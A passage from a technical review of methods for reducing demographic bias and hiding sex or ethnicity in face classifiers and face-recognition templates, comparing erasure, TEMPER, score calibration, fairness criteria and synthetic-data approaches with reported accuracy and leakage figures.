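| 5 points | 40 of 40 | 37 of 40 | 33 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| 10 points | 40 of 40 | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 | 34 of 40 |

MANCE++ has a clear advantage when the limit is tight, but the two methods perform similarly at limits of 5 points and above. The manifold constraint also seems to help. At a limit of 3 points with the most correlated attributes, MANCE++ reached zero leakage for 28 attributes, while a similar procedure without the constraint did so for only 10.

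These counts probably overstate how much the methods removed. Only about 12 of the 300 test faces would have a mustache, and a probe that always answers "no mustache" has zero leakage by this measure. Even LEACE left no measured leakage for mustaches. Each probe also had only 1,200 training images, compared with about 23,000 for the attackers in He and colleagues' study. Erasure looks more complete, too, because the best stage was chosen on the same test images used for the reported result. An average loss of 3 points across five attributes could mean a loss of 15 points on one and none on the other four.

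In text experiments, Akbari and colleagues found that Obliviator usually preserved more accuracy on a target when it could use the target's labels. Supplying those labels is therefore useful when an operator has a known purpose, such as predicting hair colour. The researchers also varied how strongly the protected attribute was associated with the target. In one version of their data, 80% of the happy messages but 20% of the sad ones were in African-American English. Erasing the dialect information reduced accuracy more as the imbalance grew. The researchers attribute this to a biased estimate of dependence, but the conflict between overall and within-class independence would increase the loss even with a perfect estimate.

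### Sex is the hard case

The results for individual attributes show how much the loss from erasure depends on what an operator wants to keep. The next table gives the leakage in percentage points when the five other attributes were allowed to lose at most 3 points on average. "Over limit" means that no stage of the method met this limit.

| Erased attribute | LEACE | Obliviator, least correlated | MANCE++, least correlated | Obliviator, most correlated | MANCE++, most correlated |
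|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 37.3 | 0 | 0 | over limit | 37.3 |
| Blond hair | 5.0 | 0 | 0 | over limit | 0 |
| Black hair | 10.7 | over limit | 2.7 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Beard ("No Beard") | 7.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mustache | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the attributes to preserve were nearly unrelated to sex, such as narrow eyes and pale skin, both nonlinear methods removed all measured information about sex. When the methods had to preserve the five attributes most correlated with sex (lipstick, heavy makeup, "No Beard", "Attractive" and 5 o'clock shadow), MANCE++ left as much leakage as LEACE. When 58% of the test images showed women, as in CelebA overall, the probe still predicted sex with about 95% accuracy. Raising the limit to 5 points did not help, and none of the other methods tested removed the information about sex within that limit either.

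Zhao and Gordon's lower bound explains much of this failure. Lipstick has a correlation of 0.80 with sex, and each label covers roughly half of the faces, so the base-rate gap is about 80 points. If an embedding hid sex completely, a lipstick classifier's error rates for women and men would have to add up to at least 80%. Men make up 42% of the faces, so even if the classifier made all its mistakes on men, it would be wrong about a third of the time. A classifier that was 90% accurate before would lose more than 20 points, which would account for over 4 of the 5 points of average loss allowed. "No Beard" has a gap of 40 points, which would force an error rate of at least 17%, so the two attributes together would exceed the limit if their classifiers were at least 90% accurate before.

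## The cost to identity verification in face recognition

A face verification system declares a match when the similarity of two templates, usually the cosine of the angle between them, exceeds a threshold. Researchers usually call its false positive rate the false match rate and its true positive rate the true match rate. The false non-match rate is the share of same-person pairs that the system rejects, or 100% minus the true match rate. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches. *Mitigating Bias in Facial Recognition Systems* (Conti and Clémençon, 2024) gives the example of an airport boarding gate, where a false match could let a stranger through, while a false non-match only delays a passenger. Operators therefore set the threshold according to how many false matches they can accept. Two methods are comparable only at the same false match rate.

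### Why identity gives away sex

A template that fully identifies a person cannot be independent of that person's sex. Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *TEMPER*, give the argument:

1. Each person has one sex label, so knowing who someone is settles the label.
2. If the template R determines identity, it also determines the label C. No uncertainty about C remains once R is known, or H(C | R) = 0, where H is entropy.
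3. If R were independent of C, seeing the template would leave the uncertainty unchanged, so H(C | R) = H(C).
4. H(C) is above zero whenever the data include both women and men, so the two conditions contradict each other.

The argument proves that hiding sex reduces verification accuracy, but not that the reduction is large. Suppose a collection has 500 women and 500 men, and each woman shares a template with one man. The template then reveals nothing about sex. The system accepts every genuine pair and makes 500 false matches among 499,500 pairs of different people, a rate of about one in 1,000. In a larger population the rate would be lower. Real methods lose much more accuracy because they can't assign shared templates to known individuals. They have to transform faces they haven't seen before, using features that carry information about both identity and sex.

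The link between identity and sex also limits what removal can protect. An attacker who has a stolen template and a labelled photograph of the same person can match the two and read the person's sex from the label. Leakage tests therefore use people the attacker has never seen.

### Three earlier methods

PASS, a method by Dhar and colleagues, trains a small network on frozen ArcFace embeddings to identify people while several adversaries are trained to predict sex. Only one adversary is trained at a time, because the researchers reasoned that if all were trained together, the network could move the information about sex to a new part of the embedding, then move it back once the adversaries no longer detected it there. On IJB-C, a collection of photographs and video frames, a probe's accuracy at predicting sex fell from 82.1% to 73.7%, and the true match rate at a false match rate of 1 in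 10,000 fell from 95.3% to 94.6%.

Morales, Fierrez and colleagues (2019), in *SensitiveNets*, reported a larger reduction. Their training objective separates different people and pushes a sex classifier towards producing the same output for every face. A neural network's accuracy at predicting sex fell from 97.7% to 58.8%, while verification accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild fell from 98.4% to 95.8%.

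PFRNet (2020) splits an embedding into an identity code and an attribute code. It then matches the moments of the identity code, such as its mean and variance, across groups, which is a simple form of distribution matching.

### How TEMPER works

TEMPER is a post-hoc method, so an operator can adopt it without enrolling everyone again. Training works as follows when sex is the attribute to remove:

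1. A linear map turns the 512 numbers of an embedding into a shorter template of k numbers, for example 22 or 42, and scales it to length 1. The map starts from principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the k directions in which the embeddings vary most.
2. The training program draws a batch of 64 people, half of them women, with four photographs each.
3. An auxiliary classifier takes three training steps to predict sex from the short templates. Its training data include templates saved from earlier batches, so that the map gains less by returning to an old arrangement.
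4. The map takes one step that makes the classifier less certain. If p is the predicted probability that a face is a woman's, the uncertainty is −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is greatest at p = 0.5.
5. The same step keeps the similarity between two templates of one person close to the similarity between their original embeddings. Without this relational term, the map could satisfy step 4 by giving everyone the same template.
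6. A decoder tries to rebuild the original embedding from the short template and a second code, which may contain sex. This encourages the template to retain other information.

Step 4 aims for uncertainty instead of error because a classifier that was always wrong would reveal sex as clearly as one that was always right. The full objective is

L = L_rec + 100 · L_rel + λ · L_ent + L_KL

L_rec is the decoder's error, L_rel is the relational term, and L_ent is the negative of the classifier's uncertainty. L_KL limits how much information the two codes can hold. After training, the operator keeps only the linear map, which does not require the sex of a new face as input.

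### Verification accuracy at equal leakage

Öztürk and colleagues trained every method on embeddings of VGGFace2, a large face collection. They measured verification performance and sex leakage on IJB-C, and ethnicity leakage on Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW), which labels faces African, Asian, Caucasian or Indian. They tried to recover each attribute with four kinds of attacker: a neural network, logistic regression, a nearest-neighbour classifier and a support vector machine. They took the highest balanced accuracy among the four as the leakage.

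The comparison covered ten earlier methods and two controls that use no attribute labels. One control keeps only the first k principal components, and the other keeps k random coordinates. At one false match in 1,000 on IJB-C, the original embeddings had a true match rate of 97.6%. Attackers could predict sex from them with 96.0% balanced accuracy and ethnicity with 90.0%. The table gives the highest true match rate for selected methods at or below each level of leakage.

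| Method | Sex, at most 52.5% | Sex, at most 60% | Ethnicity, at most 27.5% | Ethnicity, at most 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEMPER | 82.4% | 94.2% | 79.6% | 95.0% |
| FaRM | 76.7% | 80.0% | not reached | 79.9% |
| PE-MIU | 64.7% | 87.9% | not reached | 94.6% |
| Multi-IVE | 15.7% | 68.8% | 20.8% | 80.8% |
| PCA control | 5.1% | 82.3% | 37.3% | 82.2% |

FaRM, designed for text, trains a network to spread out the embeddings within each group. PE-MIU shuffles blocks of the template, and Multi-IVE deletes the principal components that best predict the attribute. Guessing would give 50% for sex and 25% for ethnicity, so the values in the first and third columns are close to chance.

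With sex leakage of at most 52.5%, TEMPER rejects 17.6% of genuine pairs at one false match in 1,000, about seven times as many as the original embeddings. At one in 10,000, its true match rate is 71.0%, against 96.3% for the originals. Most of the loss at one in 1,000 comes from reducing leakage from 55% to 52.5%, which lowers the true match rate from 92.1% to 82.4%. The 82.4% figure is also sensitive to the exact leakage limit, since another TEMPER setting kept 88.2% with leakage that also rounds to 52.5%, presumably just above the limit.

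Most of the reduction in leakage comes from shortening the template. Keeping only 22 principal components, without using sex labels, cut leakage from 96.0% to 58.4%, and TEMPER's training lowered it to 52.2% at the same length. The labels are useful mainly because they let TEMPER reach a given leakage with a longer template, which identifies people better. But with a 256-number template, leakage stayed at 95.5% or more no matter how strongly the researchers weighted the entropy term.

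Adding the relational term to a simplified version of the method with 42 numbers raised the true match rate from 70.9% to 84.0% and slightly reduced leakage. At the same fairness weight, starting the full method from random weights instead of PCA left the true match rate almost unchanged but raised leakage from 51.7% to 65.8%.

The earlier methods did much worse in this comparison than in their own papers. Sex leakage never fell below 92% for SensitiveNets or below about 91% for PASS at a usable true match rate. PFRNet went below 92% only by making nearly all templates alike, which left it accepting fewer than 0.1% of genuine pairs. LEACE prevents linear probes from predicting sex, but the neural network still did so with 96.0% accuracy.

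Stronger attackers explain part of the difference. Dhar and colleagues' probe predicted sex from the original ArcFace embeddings with only 82.1% accuracy, so it evidently missed some of the information about sex in them. Morales and colleagues trained their classifiers on 9,000 images, whereas VGGFace2 has about 3.1 million. Reimplementation may explain some of the rest, because neither SensitiveNets nor PFRNet has public code.

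TEMPER protects ethnicity less reliably than sex. When Öztürk and colleagues trained attackers on half of the people in RFW and tested them on the other half, leakage exceeded 27.5% at every ethnicity setting they tried, with the two lowest values at 28.7% and 30.0%. At the setting with the 95.0% true match rate, leakage rose from 36.2% to 53.4%, higher than for PE-MIU, FaRM or Multi-IVE. In the same kind of test for sex, leakage rose to 53.6% at one setting and stayed within 52.5% at another.

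The loss also depends on the photographs. IJB-C combines several images of a person into one template when available, while RFW compares single images. The TEMPER setting that kept 94.2% on IJB-C kept 75.4% on RFW, compared with 96.8% for the original embeddings. The RFW figures are rough because only 12 false matches determine the threshold.

### Lower leakage and equal error rates

Öztürk and colleagues also compared errors for women and men on IJB-C, using a single threshold for everyone that gave an overall false match rate of about 1 in 1,000. They used the TEMPER setting with 57.0% sex leakage, although another setting brought leakage closer to chance.

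| Templates | False matches per 1,000, women | False matches per 1,000, men | False non-matches, women | False non-matches, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.7 | 1.5 | 3.2% | 1.7% |
| TEMPER | 0.97 | 0.89 | 7.8% | 4.5% |
| PCA control, 22 numbers | 0.94 | 0.90 | 21.2% | 16.3% |

TEMPER almost equalised the false match rates of women and men. The Gini index of these rates, which for two groups is their difference divided by their sum, fell from 0.29 to 0.04. But the overall false non-match rate rose from 2.3% to 5.9%, and the absolute difference in this rate between women and men, the equal opportunity gap, more than doubled from 1.5 to 3.3 percentage points.

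Hiding sex completely would equalise false match rates at every threshold, at least for random pairs, but not necessarily false non-match rates. This is why the results for the two differ. A false match involves two different people, and if women's and men's templates have the same distribution, two randomly chosen women are as likely to be falsely matched as two men, or a woman and a man. False non-matches depend on how much one person's templates vary between photographs, which can differ between women and men even when the distributions are the same.

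Face templates that hide sex can still produce unequal error rates. As an extreme example, suppose each template is a point on a circle, and the points for women and men are both spread evenly around it, so nobody can tell sex from a single point. Suppose also that two photographs of the same man are always 5 degrees apart and two of the same woman 15 degrees apart. A system that accepts pairs less than 10 degrees apart would recognise every man and reject every woman, although its false match rates would be equal for both sexes.

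Error rates can be equal for men and women even when the templates reveal sex. If everyone's photographs varied by 5 degrees, adding a third number to each template, +1 for women and −1 for men, would make sex obvious but leave the two groups' error rates equal.

Sex also helped verification with the original embeddings. The false match rate within each sex was above the overall rate of about one in 1,000, so false matches between a woman and a man must have been rarer than that. After TEMPER, the rate within each sex was close to the overall rate, which means the system wrongly matched women with men about as often as it wrongly matched people of the same sex. Matching had to be stricter to keep false matches at the same level.

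For ethnicity, TEMPER reduced the Gini index of the false match rates from 0.30 to 0.12. The false match rate for Asian faces was about five times the rate for Caucasian faces before removal and about 1.6 times afterwards. Removal did not help where there was little disparity to begin with. On RFW, women and men had similar false match rates before removal, and the index rose from 0.05 to 0.10 at a false match rate of one in 100.

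PASS also had mixed effects on the gap between women's and men's true match rates. The gap widened from 1.5 to 2.3 percentage points at a false match rate of one in 10,000, but narrowed from 1.3 to 1.0 at one in 1,000.

### Equalising scores without hiding the attribute

A developer who only wants equal error rates can adjust the match scores directly. Kotwal and Marcel, in *Mitigating Demographic Bias in Face Recognition via Regularized Score Calibration* (2024), fine-tune the recognition network for this purpose. For each ethnic group they fit a curve that converts a match score s into the probability that two photographs show the same person:

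g(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(a · s + b))

One penalty encourages each group's scores to fit that group's curve, and another penalises differences in a and b between groups. If the curves coincide, a given score means the same thing for every group.

Fine-tuning a 100-layer network on VGGFace2 raised accuracy on RFW from 96.7% to 97.8% and reduced the standard deviation of accuracy across ethnic groups from 0.96 to 0.60 points. But the baseline had no extra training, so some of the improvement may come from the additional data rather than the penalties. Fine-tuning on MORPH, where about three quarters of the images show Black people, lowered accuracy to 95.7% and slightly increased the standard deviation, to 0.99. The test also used a lenient threshold, at which the fine-tuned network accepted about 2% of pairs of different people as matches, so it does not show how the method would affect accuracy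 at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000.

Conti and Clémençon tested a different adjustment at stricter thresholds. They left the recognition network unchanged and added a small network that modifies its embeddings. During training, they compared each photograph with a person's average embedding, which is much faster than comparing all pairs of photographs. They then found each score's percentile within its own ethnic group and replaced the score with the one at the same percentile among Caucasian faces. For example, if the 5th percentile for genuine pairs is 0.55 among Asian faces and 0.62 among Caucasian faces, a genuine Asian pair scoring 0.55 gets a target of 0.62. The small network learns to produce these target scores and does not need ethnicity labels after training.

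On RFW, at one false match in 10,000, the adjustment lowered the false non-match rate from 6.19% to 6.10% and the highest group false match rate from 2.68 to 2.04 times the groups' geometric mean. PASS, applied to the same embeddings to remove ethnicity, raised the false non-match rate to 18.62% and the ratio to 2.77. On the dataset from the 2020 FairFace challenge, which is unrelated to the FairFace collection with seven ethnic groups, the adjustment reduced the corresponding ratio for skin tone from 3.15 to 1.51 but raised false non-matches from 26.7% to 28.7%. On the training data, it reduced false non-matches for Asian and Indian faces but increased them for Caucasian faces.

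Neither method is designed to hide ethnicity, and neither paper reports whether an attacker could still recover it. Conti and Clémençon choose not to remove it, calling demographic characteristics "an essential part of one's identity". Their small network can pass most of the original embedding through unchanged, so ethnicity probably remains readable. That would explain why the method loses so little accuracy, but it also means there is no evidence that the method protects privacy.

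Chettaoui, Damer and Boutros, in *Mitigating Bias with Words* (2025), try to make ethnicity ambiguous without any training. They use models such as CLIP, which represent images and text in the same space. The method computes text embeddings for phrases such as "a photo of a African person", finds the group whose text best matches the face, and adds the average text embedding of the other groups:

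new template = image embedding + average text embedding of the other groups

With CLIP on RFW, accuracy rose from 72.20% to 72.25%, and its standard deviation across ethnic groups fell from 4.81 to 4.46 points. A similar adjustment for sex on another dataset, BFW, reduced the standard deviation from 2.72 to 2.58. These gains are small, and CLIP is a weak recogniser on RFW, where guessing would give 50% and the 100-layer network above reached 96.7% before fine-tuning. The results therefore provide little evidence of how much accuracy a system good enough to deploy would lose.

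The new templates are less similar to the text for the person's own group, but ethnicity may still be readable from them. The adjustment adds the same vector for everyone whom CLIP assigns to the same group. A newly trained classifier might learn to recognise that vector, so the adjustment could even help an attacker infer ethnicity.

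## Whether the trade-off can be avoided

Most of the losses described so far depend on choices that a developer could make differently: a fairness criterion that conflicts with unequal base rates, an ordinary training method, a dataset with few blond men, a single classifier for everyone, and the use of the dataset's labels to judge accuracy. Researchers have changed each of these, and several report greater fairness with little or no loss of accuracy. These claims depend on how the researchers measure disparity, which baseline they use, and whether they try to remove the protected attribute at all.

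### Matching within classes with balanced error

When base rates differ, a classifier must make mistakes to satisfy demographic parity, but a perfect classifier satisfies equalized odds. Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019) used this difference in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, where they train an encoder against two adversaries. If the task were to predict whether someone is blond, one adversary would try to predict sex among blond people and the other among everyone else.

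They also replace the ordinary task loss with the balanced error rate, the share of positives the classifier misses plus the share of negatives it wrongly labels positive. Minimising this rate directly is intractable, so the method weights each example by the inverse frequency of its class. About one CelebA face in seven is blond, so each blond face would count about six times as much as each non-blond face.

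If women's and men's embeddings match perfectly within each class, every classifier that uses them has the same true positive rate (TPR), false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR = 1 − TPR) for both sexes. It follows that

- parity gap = base-rate gap × |TPR − FPR|
- difference in error rates = base-rate gap × |FPR − FNR|

Suppose a beard classifier misses 12% of beards and wrongly labels 8% of beardless men and women as bearded. If 40% of men and no women have beards, the parity gap, which is the difference between the shares of men and women labeled bearded, is 0.40 × (88 − 8) = 32 points. The error rates are 9.6% for men and 8% for women, a difference of 1.6 points. A perfect classifier would make no errors, but its parity gap would be 40 points.

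Matching within classes avoids the lower bound by leaving most of the demographic parity gap in place. It also leaves some information about sex in the embedding, because the target is correlated with sex.

Zhao and colleagues tested their method on two tabular datasets but not on faces. On COMPAS, a set of criminal records in which 47% of people reoffended, every fairness method they tested increased the error, and theirs increased it least. On Adult, where 25% of people have the higher income, only their method nearly eliminated the difference in error rates, which stayed at around 12 points with the others. But its total error rose considerably, which the researchers attribute to using balanced error on imbalanced data.

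Blond hair and mustaches are rarer than high incomes are in the Adult dataset, so a developer should expect a similar rise in plain error. Balanced training can lower plain accuracy while raising balanced accuracy, as it did for mustaches, so part of that rise would come from the choice of measure.

A classifier can satisfy equalized odds without losing accuracy only if the embedding allows nearly perfect classification. The earlier embedding that mixed hair and makeup cues did not allow this. Beards present a more basic obstacle because CelebA has almost no bearded women to match with bearded men.

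### Equal precision

Predictive parity requires equal precision: when the classifier labels someone blond, it should be right equally often for women and men. A perfect classifier meets this criterion too. The method in *Fair Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Predictive Parity* changes only the decision thresholds of a trained network:

1. For each possible threshold for one sex, it finds the threshold for the other sex that gives the same precision.
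2. Among these pairs of thresholds, it chooses the one with the lowest error on validation images.

One adjustment method reduced the precision gap for blond hair by 9 points and accuracy by only 0.1 points, compared with a ResNet50 trained without a fairness term. These figures are averages over ten runs. For "Attractive", the gap similarly fell from 16.9 to 7.5 points and accuracy from 82.6% to 82.5%. But the adjustment sometimes widened the precision gap, as it did for narrow eyes, from 6.3 to 11.0 points.

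The loss of accuracy is small partly because ordinary training already tends to produce scores that mean the same thing in every group. In a simulation with base rates of 20% and 60%, the best unconstrained classifier had a precision gap of 11.3 points. Closing the gap completely lowered the best possible accuracy only from 78.1% to 77.8%.

The method works well only if the classifier's precision in every group is at least as high as the highest base rate in any group. Suppose 90% of women are young, and the classifier is right about 85% of the men it labels young. Even if it labelled every woman young, its precision for women would be 90%. To bring that down to 85%, it would have to reject some of the women who look youngest while accepting women who look older. The paper calls this within-group unfairness and recommends another criterion in such cases. In CelebA, the label "Young" fails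 the condition. The paper also excluded 12 attributes that were too rare or too common in one sex, including gray hair and all five facial-hair labels.

Equal precision can also conflict with equal detection rates. In the earlier table of invented counts, precision is 73% for women and 50% for men. A higher threshold for men might leave 11 men labelled blond, 8 of them correctly, which would raise men's precision to 73%. But the classifier would then find 40% of blond men instead of 50%, and the equal opportunity gap would widen from 40 to 50 points.

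A classifier that finds 90% of blond people and mislabels 5% of others, in both sexes, satisfies equalized odds. But if 23% of women and 2% of men are blond, about 84% of the women it labels blond are actually blond, compared with only about 27% of the men. Zhao and colleagues cite a proof that no imperfect classifier can satisfy both criteria when base rates differ, so a developer has to choose between them. Using separate thresholds for women and men also requires knowing each person's sex at the time of prediction, and it leaves the embedding unchanged.

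### Training a better network

If the baseline makes avoidable mistakes, a better training method can improve accuracy and fairness together. This does not show that the fairness term itself leaves accuracy intact. Testing that requires a baseline with the same training improvements but no fairness term.

*Fair Feature Distillation for Visual Recognition*, by Jung, Lee and colleagues, uses an ordinary "teacher" network to train a "student" network of the same design. For each target class, a maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) penalty pulls the student's embeddings of women and of men towards the teacher's embeddings of both sexes together. Averaging over the sexes is meant to cancel features specific to one sex and keep those useful for both. Each training batch contains equal numbers of every combination of class and sex.

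Park and colleagues instead changed the contrastive loss, which they had shown rewards information about sex. The original loss separates a blond woman, for example, from everyone who isn't blond. Many of those people are men, so information about sex helps the encoder to tell them apart from her. The new loss separates her only from women who aren't blond, while still pulling her towards blond men. Information about sex then no longer helps and can increase the loss. They also gave small groups the same weight as large ones.

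*SHaSaM* extends this approach by choosing the most informative faces for each batch. For a set of attractive women, for example, it selects the attractive men who look least like them and the unattractive women who look most like them. Its loss then pulls the attractive men closer to the set and pushes the unattractive women away.

All three methods were tested on the CelebA label "Attractive" with sex as the protected attribute. The equalized odds gap in the table is the mean of the two differences in error rates, in percentage points.

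| Method | Accuracy, baseline | Accuracy, method | Gap, baseline | Gap, method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature distillation, original study | 78.3% | 80.2% | 21.0 | 5.5 |
| Feature distillation, repeated in 2022 | 79.6% | 78.0% | 27.8 | 7.4 |
| Fair contrastive learning | 79.6% | 79.1% | 27.8 | 6.5 |
| Hard-sample mining (SHaSaM) | 79.6% | 81.3% | 27.8 | 5.5 |

Feature distillation raised accuracy in Jung and colleagues' original study but lowered it when Park and colleagues repeated the experiment. The studies used different networks, but the test images probably also contributed to the difference. Jung and colleagues tested on equal numbers of attractive women, unattractive women, attractive men and unattractive men. Sex does not predict the label in such a test set, so using sex does not make a classifier more accurate.

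The baseline classifier in *Fairness GAN* shows how large this effect can be. It correctly classified 88% of attractive women, 60% of other women, 58% of attractive men and 91% of other men. Its accuracy would be about 80% on faces in CelebA's proportions but only 74% on a set with equal numbers from each group. Replacing it with a classifier that was correct for 74% of each group would lower accuracy by about 6 points on CelebA's mix but would not change it on the balanced set.

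Balanced sampling also explains most of the original improvement. When Jung and colleagues used it without a penalty, accuracy was 79.7% and the gap was 4.9 points, slightly smaller than with distillation. An MMD penalty without a teacher gave 79.8% accuracy and a gap of 2.6 points. The teacher was more useful on the UTKFace dataset, where the task was to predict age group and ethnicity was the protected attribute. There, the MMD penalty alone lowered accuracy from 74.5% to 72.4%, while distillation kept accuracy at 74.7% and reduced the gap from 21.9 to 17.8 points.

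Fair contrastive learning reduced accuracy slightly, to 0.5 points below an ordinary network and 1.4 points below the original contrastive loss, which had an equalized odds gap of 30.5 points. Some other tests showed larger losses, such as 2.3 points when sex and age were protected together. Adding generated faces to the training data brought accuracy for "Attractive" back to 79.6%, the same as the ordinary network, with a gap of only 4.2 points. This is one of the stronger results suggesting that the loss can be avoided, although it covers only one label and one fairness measure.

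The improvement reported in *SHaSaM* depends on the baseline. Its figures for the ordinary network are identical to those that Park and colleagues published in 2022, so they are probably copied from the earlier paper. The paper's own comparisons separate the effect of choosing better training faces from that of the fairness loss:

| Training faces | Loss | Accuracy | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
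| Random | Original contrastive loss | 80.5% | 30.5 points |
| Random | SHaSaM's fairness loss | 80.3% | 5.7 points |
| Selected | Original contrastive loss | 81.5% | 24.6 points |
| Selected | SHaSaM's fairness loss | 81.3% | 5.6 points |

Selecting the faces raised accuracy by 1 point with either loss. The fairness loss lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, with or without selection, and removed most of the gap. The network was therefore more accurate than the ordinary one because of the selection, not the fairness loss.

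The method also did well on some other labels. For bags under the eyes, accuracy rose from 83.9% to 85.8% and the gap fell from 15.0 to 2.6 points. When the network had to predict a big nose and bags under the eyes together, accuracy fell from 72.6% to 71.8%. A vision transformer trained with the fairness constraint reached 84.0% accuracy for "Attractive" with a gap of 5.3 points, but there is no unconstrained transformer to compare it with, so the result does not show how the constraint affected accuracy.

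None of these results shows that the embeddings hide sex. Park and colleagues plot the embeddings in two dimensions, where they separate by the target label but no longer clearly by sex. Such a plot cannot replace a probe, since *FairSplit* found that sex was easy to recover from embeddings that gave much smaller disparities.

### Finer features without group labels

Zietlow and colleagues traced much of the disparity in image classifiers to errors caused by learning from a limited training set. If so, features that generalise better should most help the group with lower accuracy. Manzoor and Rattani tested this idea in *FineFACE* (2024) without using sex labels in training. They divided a ResNet50 into three overlapping classifiers. The shallowest uses early layers, which detect edges and colours, and the deepest uses the whole network. Each marks the part of the image that most influenced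 its prediction, and the others train on enlarged crops of that part. The final score averages eight predictions.

The researchers evaluated 13 attributes, including four hair colours. Average accuracy rose from 92.5% to 92.9%, and the equal opportunity gap fell from 12.5 to 1.2 points. The true positive rate rose from 67.9% to 76.5%, so the network did not narrow the gap by detecting the attributes less often. The next table gives accuracy for whichever sex the classifier was less accurate on.

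| Attribute | Ordinary ResNet50 | FineFACE |
|---|---|---|
| Black hair | 86.4% | 90.5% |
| Blond hair | 92.0% | 94.4% |
| Brown hair | 81.3% | 89.1% |
| Gray hair | 95.3% | 98.4% |
| Narrow eyes | 92.0% | 88.0% |

These are among the most encouraging results for hair colour, because they show higher accuracy for the worse-served sex. But averaged over the 13 attributes, accuracy for the better-served sex fell from 94.5% to 92.9%. Manzoor and Rattani describe their result as Pareto-efficient, meaning that nobody can gain without someone else losing. On average, their method does not meet the stricter standard that no group may lose accuracy.

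FineFACE is also not designed to remove sex from the embedding. Its results concern error rates, and better hair-colour predictions would normally leave a parity gap close to the base-rate gap. An operator who needs parity or privacy would still have to add another method, which might reduce the accuracy gained from the better features.

### Adding synthetic faces

A developer can also fill in rare combinations, such as blond men, with generated images. *CAT* trains an image generator called StyleGAN2 on CelebA's training images. The generator turns a list of random numbers, called a latent vector, into a face. The method then works as follows:

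1. People label a small set of generated faces as having or lacking an attribute.
2. The method finds the positions in the latent vectors where faces with the attribute have similar values, and adds positions where they differ clearly from faces without it.
3. It copies values at those positions into new random vectors, which adds the attribute to new faces. It can set cues for sex in the same way.
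4. It adds the generated faces to real ones until each attribute is equally common in women and men.

Each new face gets its label from the values copied into it, so the method doesn't need an existing classifier, which might be biased. The table compares the result with resampling, which reuses the real images in different proportions. The baseline already had equal numbers of women and men, but not equal rates of each attribute.

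| Target | Measure | Baseline | Resampling | Synthetic faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair | Average precision | 92.0% | 87.0% | 92.1% |
| Blond hair | Equal opportunity gap | 10.8 points | 4.3 points | 3.5 points |
| Big nose | Average precision | 71.2% | 62.2% | 66.5% |
| Big nose | Equal opportunity gap | 35.6 points | 12.7 points | 3.9 points |
| Mean of nine attributes | Average precision | 74.7% | 68.8% | 72.6% |
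| Mean of nine attributes | Equal opportunity gap | 23.4 points | 9.4 points | 8.4 points |

For blond hair, synthetic faces removed two thirds of the equal opportunity gap without lowering average precision. Resampling removed slightly less of the gap and lowered average precision by 5 points. This suggests that adding varied new examples works better than repeating a few real ones. But blond hair was a favourable case, since average precision across the nine attributes fell by 2.1 points with synthetic faces. Park and colleagues' fair contrastive learning also did better with generated faces, though these came from a different generator.

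The predictions for blond hair became less dependent on sex. Their distance correlation with sex, which is zero when the two are independent, fell from 0.34 to 0.23. Resampling narrowed the equal opportunity gap but raised the distance correlation to 0.69. A smaller gap in detecting blond hair therefore does not mean that a classifier uses less information about sex.

The method works only if the generator can produce convincing examples of the rare combination. CelebA may have enough blond men for this. It has almost no real examples of bearded women, so the generator would have to transfer beards from men. This might also make the faces more masculine, and a classifier trained on them could then still treat a beard as a sign of being male.

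A method can improve accuracy for the worse-served group and still widen a fairness gap. In a comparison by Manzoor and Rattani, Zietlow and colleagues' face-generation method raised average accuracy from 92.5% to 92.6% and accuracy for the worse-served sex from 90.1% to about 90.4%, but the equal opportunity gap widened from 12.5 to 15.1 points. Someone who objects to closing gaps by making results worse for the better-served group might prefer this outcome, but the method would not help a developer who has to reduce the gap to meet a limit.

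### Separate classifiers for women and men

Another approach makes the embeddings of different groups easier to tell apart. *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* trains an encoder to produce embeddings that reveal each person's group and form a separate, compact cluster for each combination of group and target class. It then trains one classifier per group. The classifier for men can therefore learn which cues identify blond hair in men, and those cues don't also have to work for women.

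A specialised classifier can be less accurate than the ordinary one because it learns from fewer faces. The method therefore compares the two on each group's validation images, uses the specialised classifier if it is at least as accurate, and otherwise keeps the ordinary one. This ensures that no group loses accuracy on the validation images. The same holds for new faces only if they resemble those images and the validation groups are large enough to measure accuracy reliably.

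The paper offers two rules for choosing between the classifiers. One picks the more accurate classifier for each group. The other minimises

largest accuracy gap between groups − λ × average accuracy

without allowing any group to do worse than under the ordinary model. This second rule can withhold an improvement. In the paper's hair-colour experiment, the ordinary model was about 77.6% accurate for one sex and 83.9% for the other. Suppose specialised classifiers reached 79.6% and 84.9%. Using both would leave a gap of 5.3 points, while using only the first would leave 4.3. Unless λ is around 2 or higher, the rule would keep the less accurate classifier for the better-served sex. Nobody would lose compared with the ordinary model, but some people would get worse predictions than the developer could provide.

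Equal accuracy is also a poor measure of fairness when base rates differ. In the invented hair-colour table, the classifier labels 90% of women and 98% of men correctly, so women seem worse served, even though it misses half of the blond men. Its accuracy for men is high mainly because few men are blond. A method that equalised accuracy could still miss half of the blond men.

The main drawback for face images is that the system needs each person's group label when it makes a prediction. The paper's justification is that doctors already use age, sex and ethnicity in diagnosis. A photo service would have to ask users for their sex or guess it from the image, and a wrong guess would send the face to the wrong classifier. The embedding also reveals more about sex than before, so an operator who wants to remove that information can't use the method. A beard classifier trained only on women would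 have almost no positive examples and would probably learn to answer "no beard" every time.

### When the labels are biased

All these comparisons treat the dataset's labels as correct. If the labels are biased against one group, a fairness penalty can lower measured accuracy while making the predictions more accurate in reality.

Suppose 50 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men have an attribute, but the labellers miss it in 20 of those men. The table compares a classifier that reproduces the labels with one that recognises the attribute perfectly.

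| Classifier | Parity gap | Accuracy against the labels | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduces the labels | 20 points | 100% | 90% |
| Recognises the attribute | 0 | 90% | 100% |

Switching from the first classifier to the second appears to lower accuracy by 10 points when measured against the labels, but actually raises it by 10. Zhao and Gordon's lower bound still holds, because it counts disagreements with whatever labels the researchers use. The 20-point gap in base rates exists only in the labels, so the errors the bound requires are errors only according to those labels.

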